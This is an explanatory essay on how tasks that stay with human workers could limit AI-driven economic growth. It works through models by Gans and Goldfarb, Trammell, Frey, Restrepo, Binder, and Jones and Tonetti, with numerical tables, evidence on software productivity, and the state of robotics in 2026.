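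In one example from the model, three tasks need skills of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 hours. Three specialists cost 3×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 9. If the first specialist needs three hours to hand over her work and the second needs half an hour, the cost rises to 18.5. The firm would then prefer to give the first two tasks to one worker with both skills, which costs 18. AI could make jobs broader by reducing the skills they need, or narrower by making it easier to hand work over. The model does not predict which effect will be larger.

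Houthakker showed that fixed recipes within firms do not make σ zero for the whole economy. Demirer and colleagues apply his reasoning to firms that differ in how well they use AI and, under strong assumptions, derive the usual production function. They assume that σ is below 1 rather than deriving it, so their result does not establish how large σ is.

### Why the last task may stay human longer

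*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) extends Kremer's model, in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, by giving each worker a fixed amount of time to divide among tasks. When a machine takes over one task, she spreads the freed time over the rest. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

Automating some tasks can improve the ones left to people, as a simple invented example shows. A worker spends two hours on each of four tasks. The quality of each task is 1 at two hours and grows with the square root of the time she spends on it, and the value of the product is the four qualities multiplied together. If a machine takes over two of the tasks and does them as well as she did, she can spend four hours on each of the other two. The quality of each rises to 1.41, and the value of the product doubles.

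The table shows how good a machine must be for the product to improve when the machine takes over the next task. The machine's quality is given relative to the worker's when she did all four tasks.

| Tasks the machine already does | Quality it needs to take over one more |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 77% |
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 200% |

A firm will therefore automate the first task even with a machine that is a third worse at it than its worker. When only the last task is left, she spends the whole day on it and does it twice as well as before, so a machine has to be twice as good as she originally was to improve on her.

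The firm's choice also depends on her pay. With a machine only as good as she originally was, the product would be worth 1 without her and 2 with her, so the firm would still prefer to do without her if her daily pay were more than 1, the whole value of the product before automation. Since the focus mechanism raises what her work is worth, it could also raise her pay towards that point. Gans makes a similar observation in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, that a retained worker can become more valuable even as the firm's alternative to employing her improves.

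Once the machine is good enough to take over the last task, the firm's output no longer depends on anyone's working hours. In the example, when the machine has twice the worker's original quality, the product is equally good with or without her, but without her the firm can make as many units as its machines and customer demand allow. The focus mechanism therefore delays full automation and makes the rise in quantity larger when it happens.

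Gans wrote his essay in response to a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans thinks this could happen to a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and spends the time on strategy, particularly if better and cheaper service brings in more clients. Without more clients, the firm would need fewer lawyers. He also expects firms to adopt tools in packages, because automating one task changes the value of automating the next.

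### Practice

Philip Trammell's working paper *Workflows and Automation* starts from the idea that doing a task makes people better at related ones. An analyst who cleans a dataset herself learns its quirks, which helps her interpret it. If she hands the cleaning to a machine, she has more time for interpretation but may do it less well.

Suppose she spends six hours cleaning the data and two interpreting it. If free software did the cleaning, but interpretation then took her eight hours, the software would save her no time. She would sensibly go on cleaning by hand, and an observer might conclude that the software was useless. If a machine could also interpret the data, she would save all eight hours at once.

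Trammell calls a cluster of tasks with strong learning effects a workflow. Automating the first few tasks in a workflow has little or no effect on output, because workers still do some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more, because it then makes sense to use the machines fully. If machines can also learn from practice and do a wider range of tasks than any one person, automating on a larger scale adds even more.

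In Gans and Goldfarb's model, doing little else makes workers better at the last task, while in Trammell's it makes them worse. Which effect is stronger probably differs between jobs. A manager may negotiate better if she never has to schedule a meeting, but an editor who no longer reads manuscripts may lose the ability to judge them. In both models, the effect of automating one task depends on how many others machines already do.

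### Deciding, checking and taking responsibility

In office work, the last human steps may involve judgment rather than skill with a particular tool. People have to decide what the work is for, check it, and answer for it if it is wrong. In the chain model, the one hour of human work left when AI does everything else covers the first two steps, because it is spent prompting the AI and checking its output.

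Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that checking will keep AI's gains small. Earlier digital tools made it faster to find, store and send information without changing it. A source found online has the same text as the library copy. A spreadsheet can pass on a wrong input but does not make up the arithmetic. AI produces the writing or code, and its errors can look plausible, so a person who knows the subject has to check it. Frey calls the time this takes the verification tax.

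Frey's example is an emergency court filing by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which contained fabricated citations and other errors made by AI. The firm's own reviewers missed the errors, and the opposing lawyers found them. Frey also cites a large study of customer support, in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average. New workers gained much more, and the most experienced gained little. He thinks the assistant worked well because the tasks were standardised and the answers were easy to judge.

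In the chain model, AI saves time on a single step if its success rate exceeds the time needed to check one attempt divided by the time needed to do the step by hand. If checking takes one hour and doing the step by hand takes five, AI has to succeed more than one time in five. If the checker has to reconstruct the reasoning, and this takes four hours, AI has to succeed more than four times in five. Frey's argument therefore depends on checking being nearly as slow as doing the work, which is plausible for a legal brief but much less so for a translation into the reader's own language.

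Whether a firm uses AI for a step also depends on how skilled the checker must be. Demirer and colleagues give an example where a step needs a worker of skill 5 for five hours, at a cost of 25. AI gets it right only one time in eight, but a worker of skill 1 can check each attempt in an hour, so the cost falls to 8 even though the work takes longer. If the checker needed skill 5, as Frey expects, the cost would be 40 and the firm would not use AI unless it succeeded more than one time in five.

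Frey also warns that when AI writes the first drafts, firms may hire and train fewer junior lawyers and analysts, and so lose the people who would have learned to check those drafts. Trammell's learning effects work the same way, but over a career instead of a working day.

AI could do the checking too. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, and a second AI system catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 45 good drafts. A person then reads 125 drafts instead of 1,000, and 20 errors get through. But if the second system has the same blind spots as the first and catches only 30 errors, 70 get through. The case for automated checking is strongest where the check does not rely on another model's opinion, such as running a program to see whether it works or looking up a citation in a court database. Some of the errors in the Sullivan & Cromwell filing were of a kind that such checks can catch.

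People also miss errors, so an AI checker only needs to be more accurate than human reviewers. But *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* estimates that the last gains in accuracy cost far more than the first, and concludes that firms will often automate part of a task and keep people for the rest. It finds that a firm acting alone would gain from automating work that accounts for only about 11% of the pay for computer vision tasks. If one provider spread the cost of development over every firm, those that used it would typically automate most of the task.

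A step that needs a person in only some cases can be much less of a bottleneck than one that needs a person in every case. In the ten-step process, a person might have to do the sixth step in only one case out of ten. Those cases take seven hours and the others take one, so the average is 1.6 hours. Output per hour is then 31 times what it was by hand, compared with seven times if every case needed the person. This gain depends on reliably recognising which cases need a person, which an AI that is confidently wrong would fail to do.

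Responsibility is harder to hand over than checking, because courts and regulators want a person or a firm to answer for the result. According to Frey, a federal judge in Texas requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted language by traditional legal research. A rule like that keeps a human step in every case, however good AI becomes. But the time that responsibility takes does not always grow in proportion to output. The head of a car company can answer for millions of brakes she has never tested, because she can rely on test rigs, samples and insurance. Frey thinks AI needs the equivalent, including audit trails and clear standards of care. Frey also expects courts, insurers and compliance departments to take much longer to develop these than AI companies take to release new models.

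### What happened in software

Software is the industry where firms have used AI most intensively to produce finished work, so it is the best place to study a process with a few human steps left. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liu Yang measured several stages of software production, and MIT Sloan summarised their results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

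If releases needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, we could use these numbers to work out coding's share of the original time. Coding at 2.8 times its old speed takes 64% less time. If everything else took as long as before, coding must have taken about 36% of the original time for the whole process to run 1.3 times as fast. Releases would then rise by only 56% even if coding took no time at all. But the 180% is the top of a range. If coding speed had only doubled, coding's share would have been 46%, and the largest possible increase in releases would be 86%.

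The gap could also have other causes. Developers may publish on a schedule and put more into each release. They may have used AI for changes that were not worth making before, which would add a lot of activity but little value. Downloads depend on how much software people want and have time to try, so they might not have risen even if every step had become faster.

In July 2026, He and colleagues reported on 802 developers who about doubled their merged work, meaning the changes accepted into a project's shared code. A colleague usually reviews each change before accepting it. If merged work doubles, either reviewers spend twice as long on it, each change gets less of their attention, or AI does some of the reviewing. Human review therefore did not stop output from doubling, but the number of merged changes does not measure their quality.

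By contrast, an earlier randomised trial by METR found that experienced open-source developers working on their own projects took about 19% longer when they had access to AI tools. Frey attributes this largely to the time they spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The tools dated from early 2025 and models have improved a great deal since, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. It does show that work can take longer overall even when AI generates output quickly.

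Programmers can test code automatically and undo most mistakes, so checking work is probably easier for them than for doctors, auditors or lawyers. Their work is also entirely digital, whereas a builder's plans still have to be built. If software releases rose by only 30% under these conditions, gains of 180% in drafting or analysis in other industries may also shrink a great deal before they reach customers.

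But the software evidence may understate the gains from AI in fields where buyers want much more than they can get. Extra apps compete for people's attention, while someone might immediately use an extra hour with a good tutor or a faster planning decision. Most software teams had also kept their pre-AI jobs and procedures, and the chain model suggests that the largest gains come after firms reorganise. People still specified, reviewed and released the software in these studies, so none of them measures what happens when the last human step is automated.

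## Whether the lagging tasks stay limited by human labour

A shortage of human labour can hold back output for decades only if machines remain unable to do the lagging tasks at a reasonable price and people still need those tasks done. Neither condition is certain to hold. If robots can lay roof tiles at a reasonable price, the number of human tilers no longer limits how many roofs get built, and if builders switch to roofs that arrive in large panels, nobody has to lay tiles.

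### High pay as a reason to automate

Scarcity raises the price of lagging tasks, which gives investors a reason to automate them. In the three-group example, once displaced workers have moved and capital has caught up, pay for the remaining work is 4 times its original level at σ = 0.5. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing one worker at a time who earns $30 an hour. It pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. At a wage of $120 an hour, it would pay for itself in about ten days, or in 15 weeks if it worked at a tenth of a person's speed. These calculations leave out power, repairs and supervision, and assume that the robot can do the job.

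A shortage of data on a task can also lead machines to improve at it. In *Data-Driven Automation*, when tasks are complements, capital goes to the tasks that are short of data, because buyers spend a shrinking share of their money on the tasks machines already do well. Machines therefore become cheaper relative to people, until firms save money by using them even on a task they do badly. If a worker costs $30 an hour and a machine needs four hours to do what the worker does in one, a firm will switch once the machine costs less than $7.50 an hour. The machine's output then adds to the data, and the machine improves.

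How many tasks machines end up doing depends on η (eta), a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a machine gains from more data. Doubling the data on a task multiplies the machine's productivity at that task by 2^η. *Data-Driven Automation* shows that machines end up doing almost every task if σ is at most 1/η, which is always true when tasks are complements.

The last tasks take a very long time to automate, though. In the long run, the share of tasks left to people shrinks in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is the time elapsed. At η = 0.2, the value in the paper's simulations, the power is −1/4, so the human share halves each time the elapsed time grows sixteenfold. In one simulation, the slowdown begins once machines do about 95% of tasks. This result assumes that the total amount of capital is fixed, and the same model produces explosive growth when capital can accumulate.

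Companies already pay for data on physical work. According to The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026), the San Francisco startup Asimov pays people to wear sensors at work and sometimes covers their whole salary. It also runs a cleaning company whose first three-hour visit is free, and later visits start at $10 an hour because a second recording of the same kitchen is worth less than the first. AgiBot, in Shanghai, built a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" where people steer robots through tasks in a mock convenience store. Figure, a Californian robot maker, describes in *Project Go-Big* a partnership with Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 homes, to build a large training dataset.

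### Directing human hands

AI could also ease the shortage before robots are ready by directing human workers. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect this to be the first of three stages of growth in physical production. For example, AI could use an earpiece or a screen to guide someone who has never repaired a boiler through repairing one. They think this stage could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. If the tenfold rise took five years, output would double every 18 months.

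Robots and other machines then replace the workers, and factories can build more factories without human labour. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this machinery could copy itself about once a year with current physical technology. In the last and most speculative stage, tiny machines assemble almost any physically possible structure.

In the three-group example, output reaches 4.0 times its original level at σ = 0.5 and 2.7 times at σ = 0.3 once workers and capital have moved. For a tenfold rise, workers in the first stage would have to get 2.5 times as much done in each hour of physical work at σ = 0.5, and 3.7 times as much at σ = 0.3. But the example covers all output, and physical output alone could rise further if people moved from services to factories and building sites.

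AI advice through an earpiece helps most when workers lack knowledge, such as which valve to close. It helps much less with plastering, which depends on manual skill gained through practice. It may be most valuable for retraining. An accountant who becomes an electrician might at first be half as productive as an experienced electrician, and AI could close some of that gap, as it did for new workers in customer support.

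### Factories that copy themselves

Binder, a researcher at the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates the speed of the robot stage from input-output tables, which record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. If AI can do all cognitive work and control machines, the economy can make every input it needs, including its workers, and the tables imply a maximum rate of growth. Binder finds that output could double roughly every year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years, and an economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the result, because they are such a small part of total output.

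Growth would be slower at first. The world has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools that make them, so Binder expects overall production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. In the meantime, investors would compete for machinery and builders, the prices of physical goods would rise, and factories might hire more people.

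Robots would not have to copy the way people work. Factories need dexterity because engineers designed them for workers with hands. A drill can be built into a robot's arm, so the robot does not need to grip it and pull a trigger. A manufacturer could also replace screws in awkward corners with parts that snap together. Redesigns like these remove the scarce task altogether, which is one reason σ tends to rise over time.

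The tables use 2017 production methods, so the estimate is conservative in one respect, since production designed for robots would grow faster. A more important assumption is that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate any machine. Binder points out that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled physical work under competent control. But the operators were humans who already knew how objects behave.

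### Robots in late 2026

By late 2026, robots could do many physical tasks once but few of them reliably. Figure tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never been in. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that they completed 56% of the trials. At that rate, a robot would complete all three chores in a row about 18% of the time, if its failures were independent. A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9% of the trials.

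Robots do better in factories, where the surroundings stay the same. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a robot made by Figure moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into place for welding in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW had to add safety barriers, partitions and better 5G coverage. The world had five million industrial robots in 2025, up 9% in a year, a pace that doubles the number every eight years. Epoch AI notes that the large majority of industrial robots still follow scripts or a remote operator.

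Price is becoming less of an obstacle. The average price of a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan, or about $23,000. The American company 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot, which remote experts can supervise when it faces something unfamiliar. But over 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainers, researchers or companies collecting data, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited by The Economist. In China, GigaAI planned to put its first 100 household robots in employees' homes. Mark Rolston, who designed a humanoid for another company, said in Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers* that such robots would get nothing done in homes in 2026.

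Optimists disagree about what robots still lack. Binder thinks the hardware is ready and only the control is lacking, whereas Bayesian Investor thinks the main obstacle is now ordinary hardware engineering, not software. The robotics company Physical Intelligence argues in *π0.5* (2025) that the biggest challenge is getting even a simple task right in a new place or with new objects. Figure's trials support this, because better training data alone raised the success rate sixfold.

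Hardware may become the limit later. The Economist reports that robot hands can be very dexterous but still cannot match the sensitivity of a human hand, which can find a grain of sand by touch. A commercial robot also has to repeat its task hundreds of times a day for years. Reflex, a Brooklyn company, wants its robots' wires to withstand at least 20 million bends.

Remote operators could loosen the limit on human labour before robots are reliable on their own. Some companies already pay workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of semi-autonomous delivery vehicles. If one operator can oversee five robots that each work at half a person's speed, she does the work of 2.5 people, and she doesn't have to live near the customers.

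### Work that growth cannot do without

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy in which AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand as the economy grows, or its price rises without limit. His possible examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science and defending the country. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while the economy grows forever, without its price rising past some ceiling. His examples include crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and possibly academic economics.

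Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck includes tasks that don't put a ceiling on output. In the production function used so far, if one task stays fixed while the others grow, its price rises without limit even at σ = 2, where output has no ceiling. Every task in that function is therefore a bottleneck by his definition. Work is supplementary only if buyers will do without it when its price gets too high. Baumol's examples include both kinds. Handmade pottery and household staff became luxuries as they grew more expensive, but people kept paying for schools.

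Restrepo assumes that machines can do any task with a finite amount of computing, and that computing power grows without limit. Suppose only people repaired power lines. The number of repairers would be fixed while the rest of the economy grew, so the price of a repair would keep rising until it passed the cost of a machine repair, however high that was. Firms would then automate the work. A hotel harpist, by contrast, would keep her job indefinitely without slowing growth if guests would never pay more than $500 for an evening of her playing and a machine needed $2,000 worth of computing to play as well.

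Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, Restrepo shows that output takes the form

Y = A × (Q + C) + N

Q is the economy's computing power, and A is the output from one more unit of it. C is the computing needed to copy the people who compete with machines, and N is the value of the other people's work, including the supplementary work that stays human. Before automation, labour and computing can multiply each other's value, as they do when σ is 1, but afterwards their contributions add up. C and N stay fixed while Q grows, so output eventually grows as fast as computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Total wages are still higher than before AI, as long as computing and labour are the only scarce resources.

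Whether output and pay change smoothly depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, firms automate each task when they can spare the chips, and wages change gradually. If it is know-how, firms can automate a task as soon as engineers solve it. People who do the last unsolved task then earn a large premium for a while, and lose it suddenly when a machine takes over.

Judging by Restrepo's estimates, computing power could be scarce for some time. He puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21 operations per second and that of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18, so the computers equal between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. To match eight billion brains, computing power would have to double every year for 16 to 23 years. But machines may need much less computing power than a brain for most jobs, in which case automation would come sooner.

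### Moravec's paradox

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* replies that physical tasks may need so much more computing than cognitive ones that people will keep doing some of them. If computing power stops growing at some maximum, people keep doing part of any essential physical task that would take more than that maximum to automate fully. If computing power grows without limit, a large but finite requirement only delays automation, and people keep the task for good only if no amount of computing would be enough. In the second case, the paper's argument therefore depends on rejecting Restrepo's assumption that a finite amount of computing can automate any task, not on finding a mistake in his reasoning.

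Growth can continue even if a task stays human forever. The paper combines cognitive and physical work with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. If each has half the weight and computing power grows 20% a year, output grows 10% a year, plus half the growth of labour and its productivity. Labour keeps half of all income. If σ were below 1, output would approach a ceiling and then grow only as fast as people got better at the physical work. The paper makes a stronger case that workers would keep a share of income than that they would hold back growth.

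In the paper's example, machines take over physical work about 81 years after cognitive work. Both dates depend on an arbitrary workforce of only 500,000 people, but the gap between them depends only on how much more computing physical work needs and how fast computing grows. By the estimates the paper cites, physical work needs between 100 and 10 million times as much computing as cognitive work. The table shows the gap in years.

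| Computing for physical work, relative to cognitive work | Computing grows 22% a year | Computing doubles every year | Computing triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 23 | 7 | 4 |
| 1,000 times | 35 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 million times | 81 | 23 | 15 |

The paper's own example is the bottom left corner. The growth rates should include better algorithms, because halving the computing a program needs is as good as doubling the number of chips. In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) report that better algorithms were worth a 22,000-fold increase in computing for language models between 2014 and 2023, or about a tripling every year. If algorithms for controlling robots improved as quickly, the right-hand column would apply.

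Thompson and colleagues doubt that progress will continue at that pace. The performance of ordinary microprocessors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Chips for AI have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits, and algorithms have limits too. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that people would remain cheaper for many of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. However, the study looked only at computer vision, and a general-purpose robot could spread its development cost over many kinds of work.

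### Human carers, teachers and performers

People may want a human to do some work even when a machine could do it just as well. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call the products of such work relational goods and list them among the reasons to doubt that AI will soon bring double-digit growth. Growth that fast requires people to keep spending heavily on what machines make. If output of automated goods rose 50% a year but people spent only 10% of their money on them, those goods would add just 5 percentage points to growth. Thompson and colleagues add that people tend to spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer.

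Restrepo accepts that people value human contact but thinks enough computing could make up for its absence. He doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if an AI one were as good as the best in the world, available at any hour and never tired. He also asks whether parents would refuse a better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked the human touch.

Thompson and colleagues answer with the example of professional athletes. Fans care that a person struggled and won, so a faster machine is not a substitute. Restrepo's argument is strongest where the person is a means to something else, such as a correct diagnosis, and weakest where the person is part of what the buyer wants, as with a live concert or a friend's wedding speech. Teaching small children and nursing the dying probably involve some of each.

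Even work that machines can never do need not limit growth. Thompson and colleagues point out that output can grow without limit if machines can do a set of tasks sufficient to sustain growth and the price of the remaining tasks has a ceiling. Binder similarly argues that babysitting and singing could stay human while production of everything physical doubled every year. But he measures physical output, which leaves out the things people may want most. If a rich population would pay almost anything for a human nurse, nursing is bottleneck work in Restrepo's sense, and abundant cheap goods would not make up for a shortage of nurses.

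### Land, energy and the law

If machines did all the work, other scarce things could still limit output. Thompson and colleagues mention rare earth minerals, which labour cannot readily make. Suppose land and other fixed resources account for a twelfth of all costs, as in the earlier example where they made up a quarter of the capital share. If everything else became unlimited, output could reach at most 12 times its original level at σ = 0.5 and 2.9 times at σ = 0.3, according to the ceiling formula. People can save land by building upward and replace one mineral with another, so σ for these resources is probably higher in the long run.

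Binder thinks natural resources would slow growth but not stop it. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would matter little. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. At today's production costs, an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would double in closer to two years than one.

Laws and licences could keep people in a task even after machines could do it well, as the rules on checking and responsibility already do in court filings. Binder expects regulation to slow automation but doubts that it could stop it, because if a state banned robots, its factories would move to a neighbouring state. This argument is convincing for steel and cars, which buyers can ship in from elsewhere, but less so for nursing homes, kindergartens and house repairs, which have to be provided where the customers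 are. A state could therefore ban machine carers for decades while its neighbour allowed them, missing out on cheaper care but keeping its factories.

### How long the lag has to last

Lagging tasks limit output only once there are too few workers to move into them. Binder supposes that people still have to do one task in 20. If the other 19 no longer need anyone, their workers can move to the remaining task, and production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. He expects engineers to have automated the last task by then.

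The table applies the same calculation to other shares. It assumes that the recipe is fixed, which is the least favourable case for growth, and that every displaced worker moves. The last three columns show how many years pass before labour runs short if production grows at the rate shown.

| Share of work that stays human | Possible growth in output | 10% a year | 30% a year | Doubling every year |
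|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 7 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 20% | 5-fold | 17 | 6 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 20-fold | 31 | 11 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 100-fold | 48 | 18 | 6.6 |

The share of work still done by humans matters more than any other number here. If AI takes over cognitive work alone, which earns about half of all pay, a shortage of workers could hold back fast growth within three years. If robots have also taken over most physical work, output could grow 30% a year for a decade before the few remaining human tasks limited it. If only half of the displaced workers could do the last 5% of tasks, output could grow 10.5-fold before reaching that limit, instead of 20-fold. At 30% a year, 10.5-fold growth would take 9 years.

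Shortages of equipment would hold back the economy before shortages of workers did. In the three-group example at σ = 0.5, once the displaced workers have moved, output takes almost six years to rise from 2.0 to 3.0 times its original level, even if people save two fifths of output. If robots could do the physical work within about five years of AI taking over the cognitive work, output would still be well short of its ceiling of 4.0 times its original level.

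Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, and thinks Jones's slower calibration implies the 2040s or later. But the lag ends only when there are enough robots to do the work. Firms installed a little over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025. If production of general-purpose robots started at that number in 2030 and doubled every year, cumulative production would pass 100 million in the eighth year. Binder expects a faster start, with annual production reaching tens of millions within a few years. At 30% growth, an eight-year lag would be long enough for labour to run short if a fifth of work stayed human, but not if a twentieth did.

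## When research itself is automated, except for some tasks

Lagging tasks limit what an economy can make with the machines it has, but people also do research to improve those machines. If AI did that research, machines would get better faster, output would rise, and the extra output would pay for more research. Many people who expect explosive growth put more weight on this loop than on any one-time gain from cheap cognitive work. But research has lagging tasks too. Someone has to run the experiments, which take time, patients, laboratories or computing power.

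### Once round the loop

Jones and Tonetti build the loop into a model of the whole economy. They write Q for the stock of ideas about how to do tasks. In the version they fit to American private business, 1% more ideas makes machines about 4.1% more productive at each task and people 0.5% more productive. As machines pull ahead, firms hand them tasks at which they used to be slightly too expensive. Output rises, and a fixed share of it goes to research, which adds to the stock of ideas:

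new ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ

R is research spending and q is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much extra spending speeds up discovery, and φ (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. A positive φ means existing ideas make new ones easier to find, and a negative φ means each discovery makes the next one harder. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and φ to −2, following a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors.

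With those values, ideas grow 1% a year only if research spending grows 3% a year. If spending stopped growing, the growth rate of ideas would halve in about 33 years. The loop slows down on its own, so automation has to be strong enough to overcome this.

### A lagging task inside research

A drug company could use AI to propose compounds, design the trial and analyse the results, but patients would still have to take the drug for months while doctors watched for side effects. In software research, by contrast, a programmer can test most ideas in minutes. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, writes that how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks.

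The production function combines these three into a speed of research. The table gives that speed relative to research without AI, assuming the lagging tasks go no faster than before.

| Share of research costs AI takes over | AI's productivity at those tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 1,000 times | 1.3 | 2.0 | 32 |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.6 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
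| 90% | 1,000 times | 2.7 | 9.9 | 501 |

As in production, having AI do more of the research tasks adds much more than making it better at the half it already does. Benjamin Jones calls the gain from a more capable AI the "marginal returns to intelligence," and in a field with strong bottlenecks this gain soon falls close to zero.

Even a large increase in research speed may not cause a lasting rise in growth. Suppose research spending grows 3% a year, ideas grow 1% a year, and AI then makes research permanently two or ten times as fast. New ideas arrive faster at first, but they also become harder to find sooner.

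| Speed of research | Growth of ideas in the first year | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | Final stock of ideas, relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.26 |
| 10 times | 10% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 2.15 |

These figures leave out the extra research that higher output would pay for, so they understate the gain. The gain would still be a level effect, though it could be dramatic. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration, with ideas growing 10% a year, machines would at first improve by about 41% a year, slowing to about 12% a year a decade later.

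For a growth effect, machines have to keep taking over research tasks. Aghion and colleagues worked this out for research in which σ is below 1. If the share of research tasks that machines do stays fixed, the growth of ideas returns to a rate set by the number of researchers. If machines instead take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks every year, researchers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, and ideas grow faster for as long as this continues:

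growth of ideas = (n + x/(1−σ)) / (1−φ)

Here n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. With n at 1%, φ at −2 and σ at 0.3, ideas grow 0.3% a year if automation stops. They grow 1.1% a year if machines keep taking over 1.7% of the remaining tasks annually, the average pace in American business since 1950, and 7% a year if machines take over 14% annually. Growth is steady in all three cases. It keeps accelerating only if the share of remaining tasks automated each year keeps rising or machines automate the last task.

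The lagging task in research may also be one that people don't do. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes many chips, so a thousand automated researchers sharing one data centre would spend much of their time waiting for it. Investors can buy more chips, unlike patients' time, although building factories and power plants takes years. Better algorithms also cut the computing that each experiment needs. However, researchers tend to want larger experiments as models grow, because an idea that works on a small model may fail on a big one. Software research could speed up a great deal on existing chips if most useful experiments can stay small, but it would soon have to wait for new chips if experiments must match the size of the newest models.

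### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mix of goods and services as the rest of the economy, so machines take over research tasks and ordinary tasks together. Jones and Tonetti run the model with two sets of numbers. In one, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in private business since 1950. In the other, the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry since 1987, and machines in every industry improve at that pace.

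| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person at the start (2020) | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% by 2030, 9.6% by 2040 |
| Income relative to the old trend | 1.13 times in 2060 | 2.4 times in 2040, 7.4 times in 2050 |

In the computer calibration, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need labour. No economy can have infinite income, and by then the model's growth would have passed every physical limit it leaves out, such as energy and land.

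The simulation in the computer calibration starts in 2020 with income already growing 4.2% a year, but the American economy shrank that year, so it makes more sense to count from whenever machines everywhere begin to improve as fast as computers have. Growth would then pass 6% after about ten years and approach 10% after twenty, or around 2047 if the change came in 2027.

Some of the acceleration in the private business calibration does not come from research. To match the historical record, Jones and Tonetti need a drag on productivity of about 0.6% a year, which might reflect resources moving to less efficient uses. They assume this drag fades slowly to zero, which would by itself add 0.6 percentage points to growth, slightly more than the whole rise from 2.0% to 2.5%. Depending on how fast the drag fades, the research loop may contribute little before 2075.

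### Three long-run cases

Jones and Tonetti fit their curve for the difficulty of automation to their estimates for four dates between 1950 and 2023. These data can't show how hard the last few tasks are to automate, so Jones and Tonetti try three possibilities.

If machines can eventually do every task at a reasonable cost, capital's share of income rises to 100% and growth explodes. If 3% of tasks stay human forever, capital's share falls to zero even though machines do the other 97%, and growth drops to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

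In the baseline case, the share of tasks done by humans shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Capital's share of income levels off at about 36%; it also levels off in Aghion and colleagues' simulation. Growth can still accelerate, because workers concentrate on ever fewer tasks.

In the private business calibration, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years in all three cases. People still did about 19% of tasks in 2023. If firms automated 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, the human share would take about 109 years to fall to 3%, when the paths diverge. They diverge somewhat sooner in the simulation because automation speeds up slightly. At the computer industry's pace of about 4% a year, the human share would reach 3% after 46 years. Whether a few tasks stay human permanently matters little for growth this century if automation continues at its past pace, but it could determine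 the path of growth within the lifetime of today's workers if automation moves much faster.

### How much of each gain comes back

Whether the loop gains or loses strength depends on how much extra output one trip round it produces. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number they call Φ (capital phi):

Φ = λ/(1−φ) × (θₗ + θₖ × sₖ/(1−sₖ))

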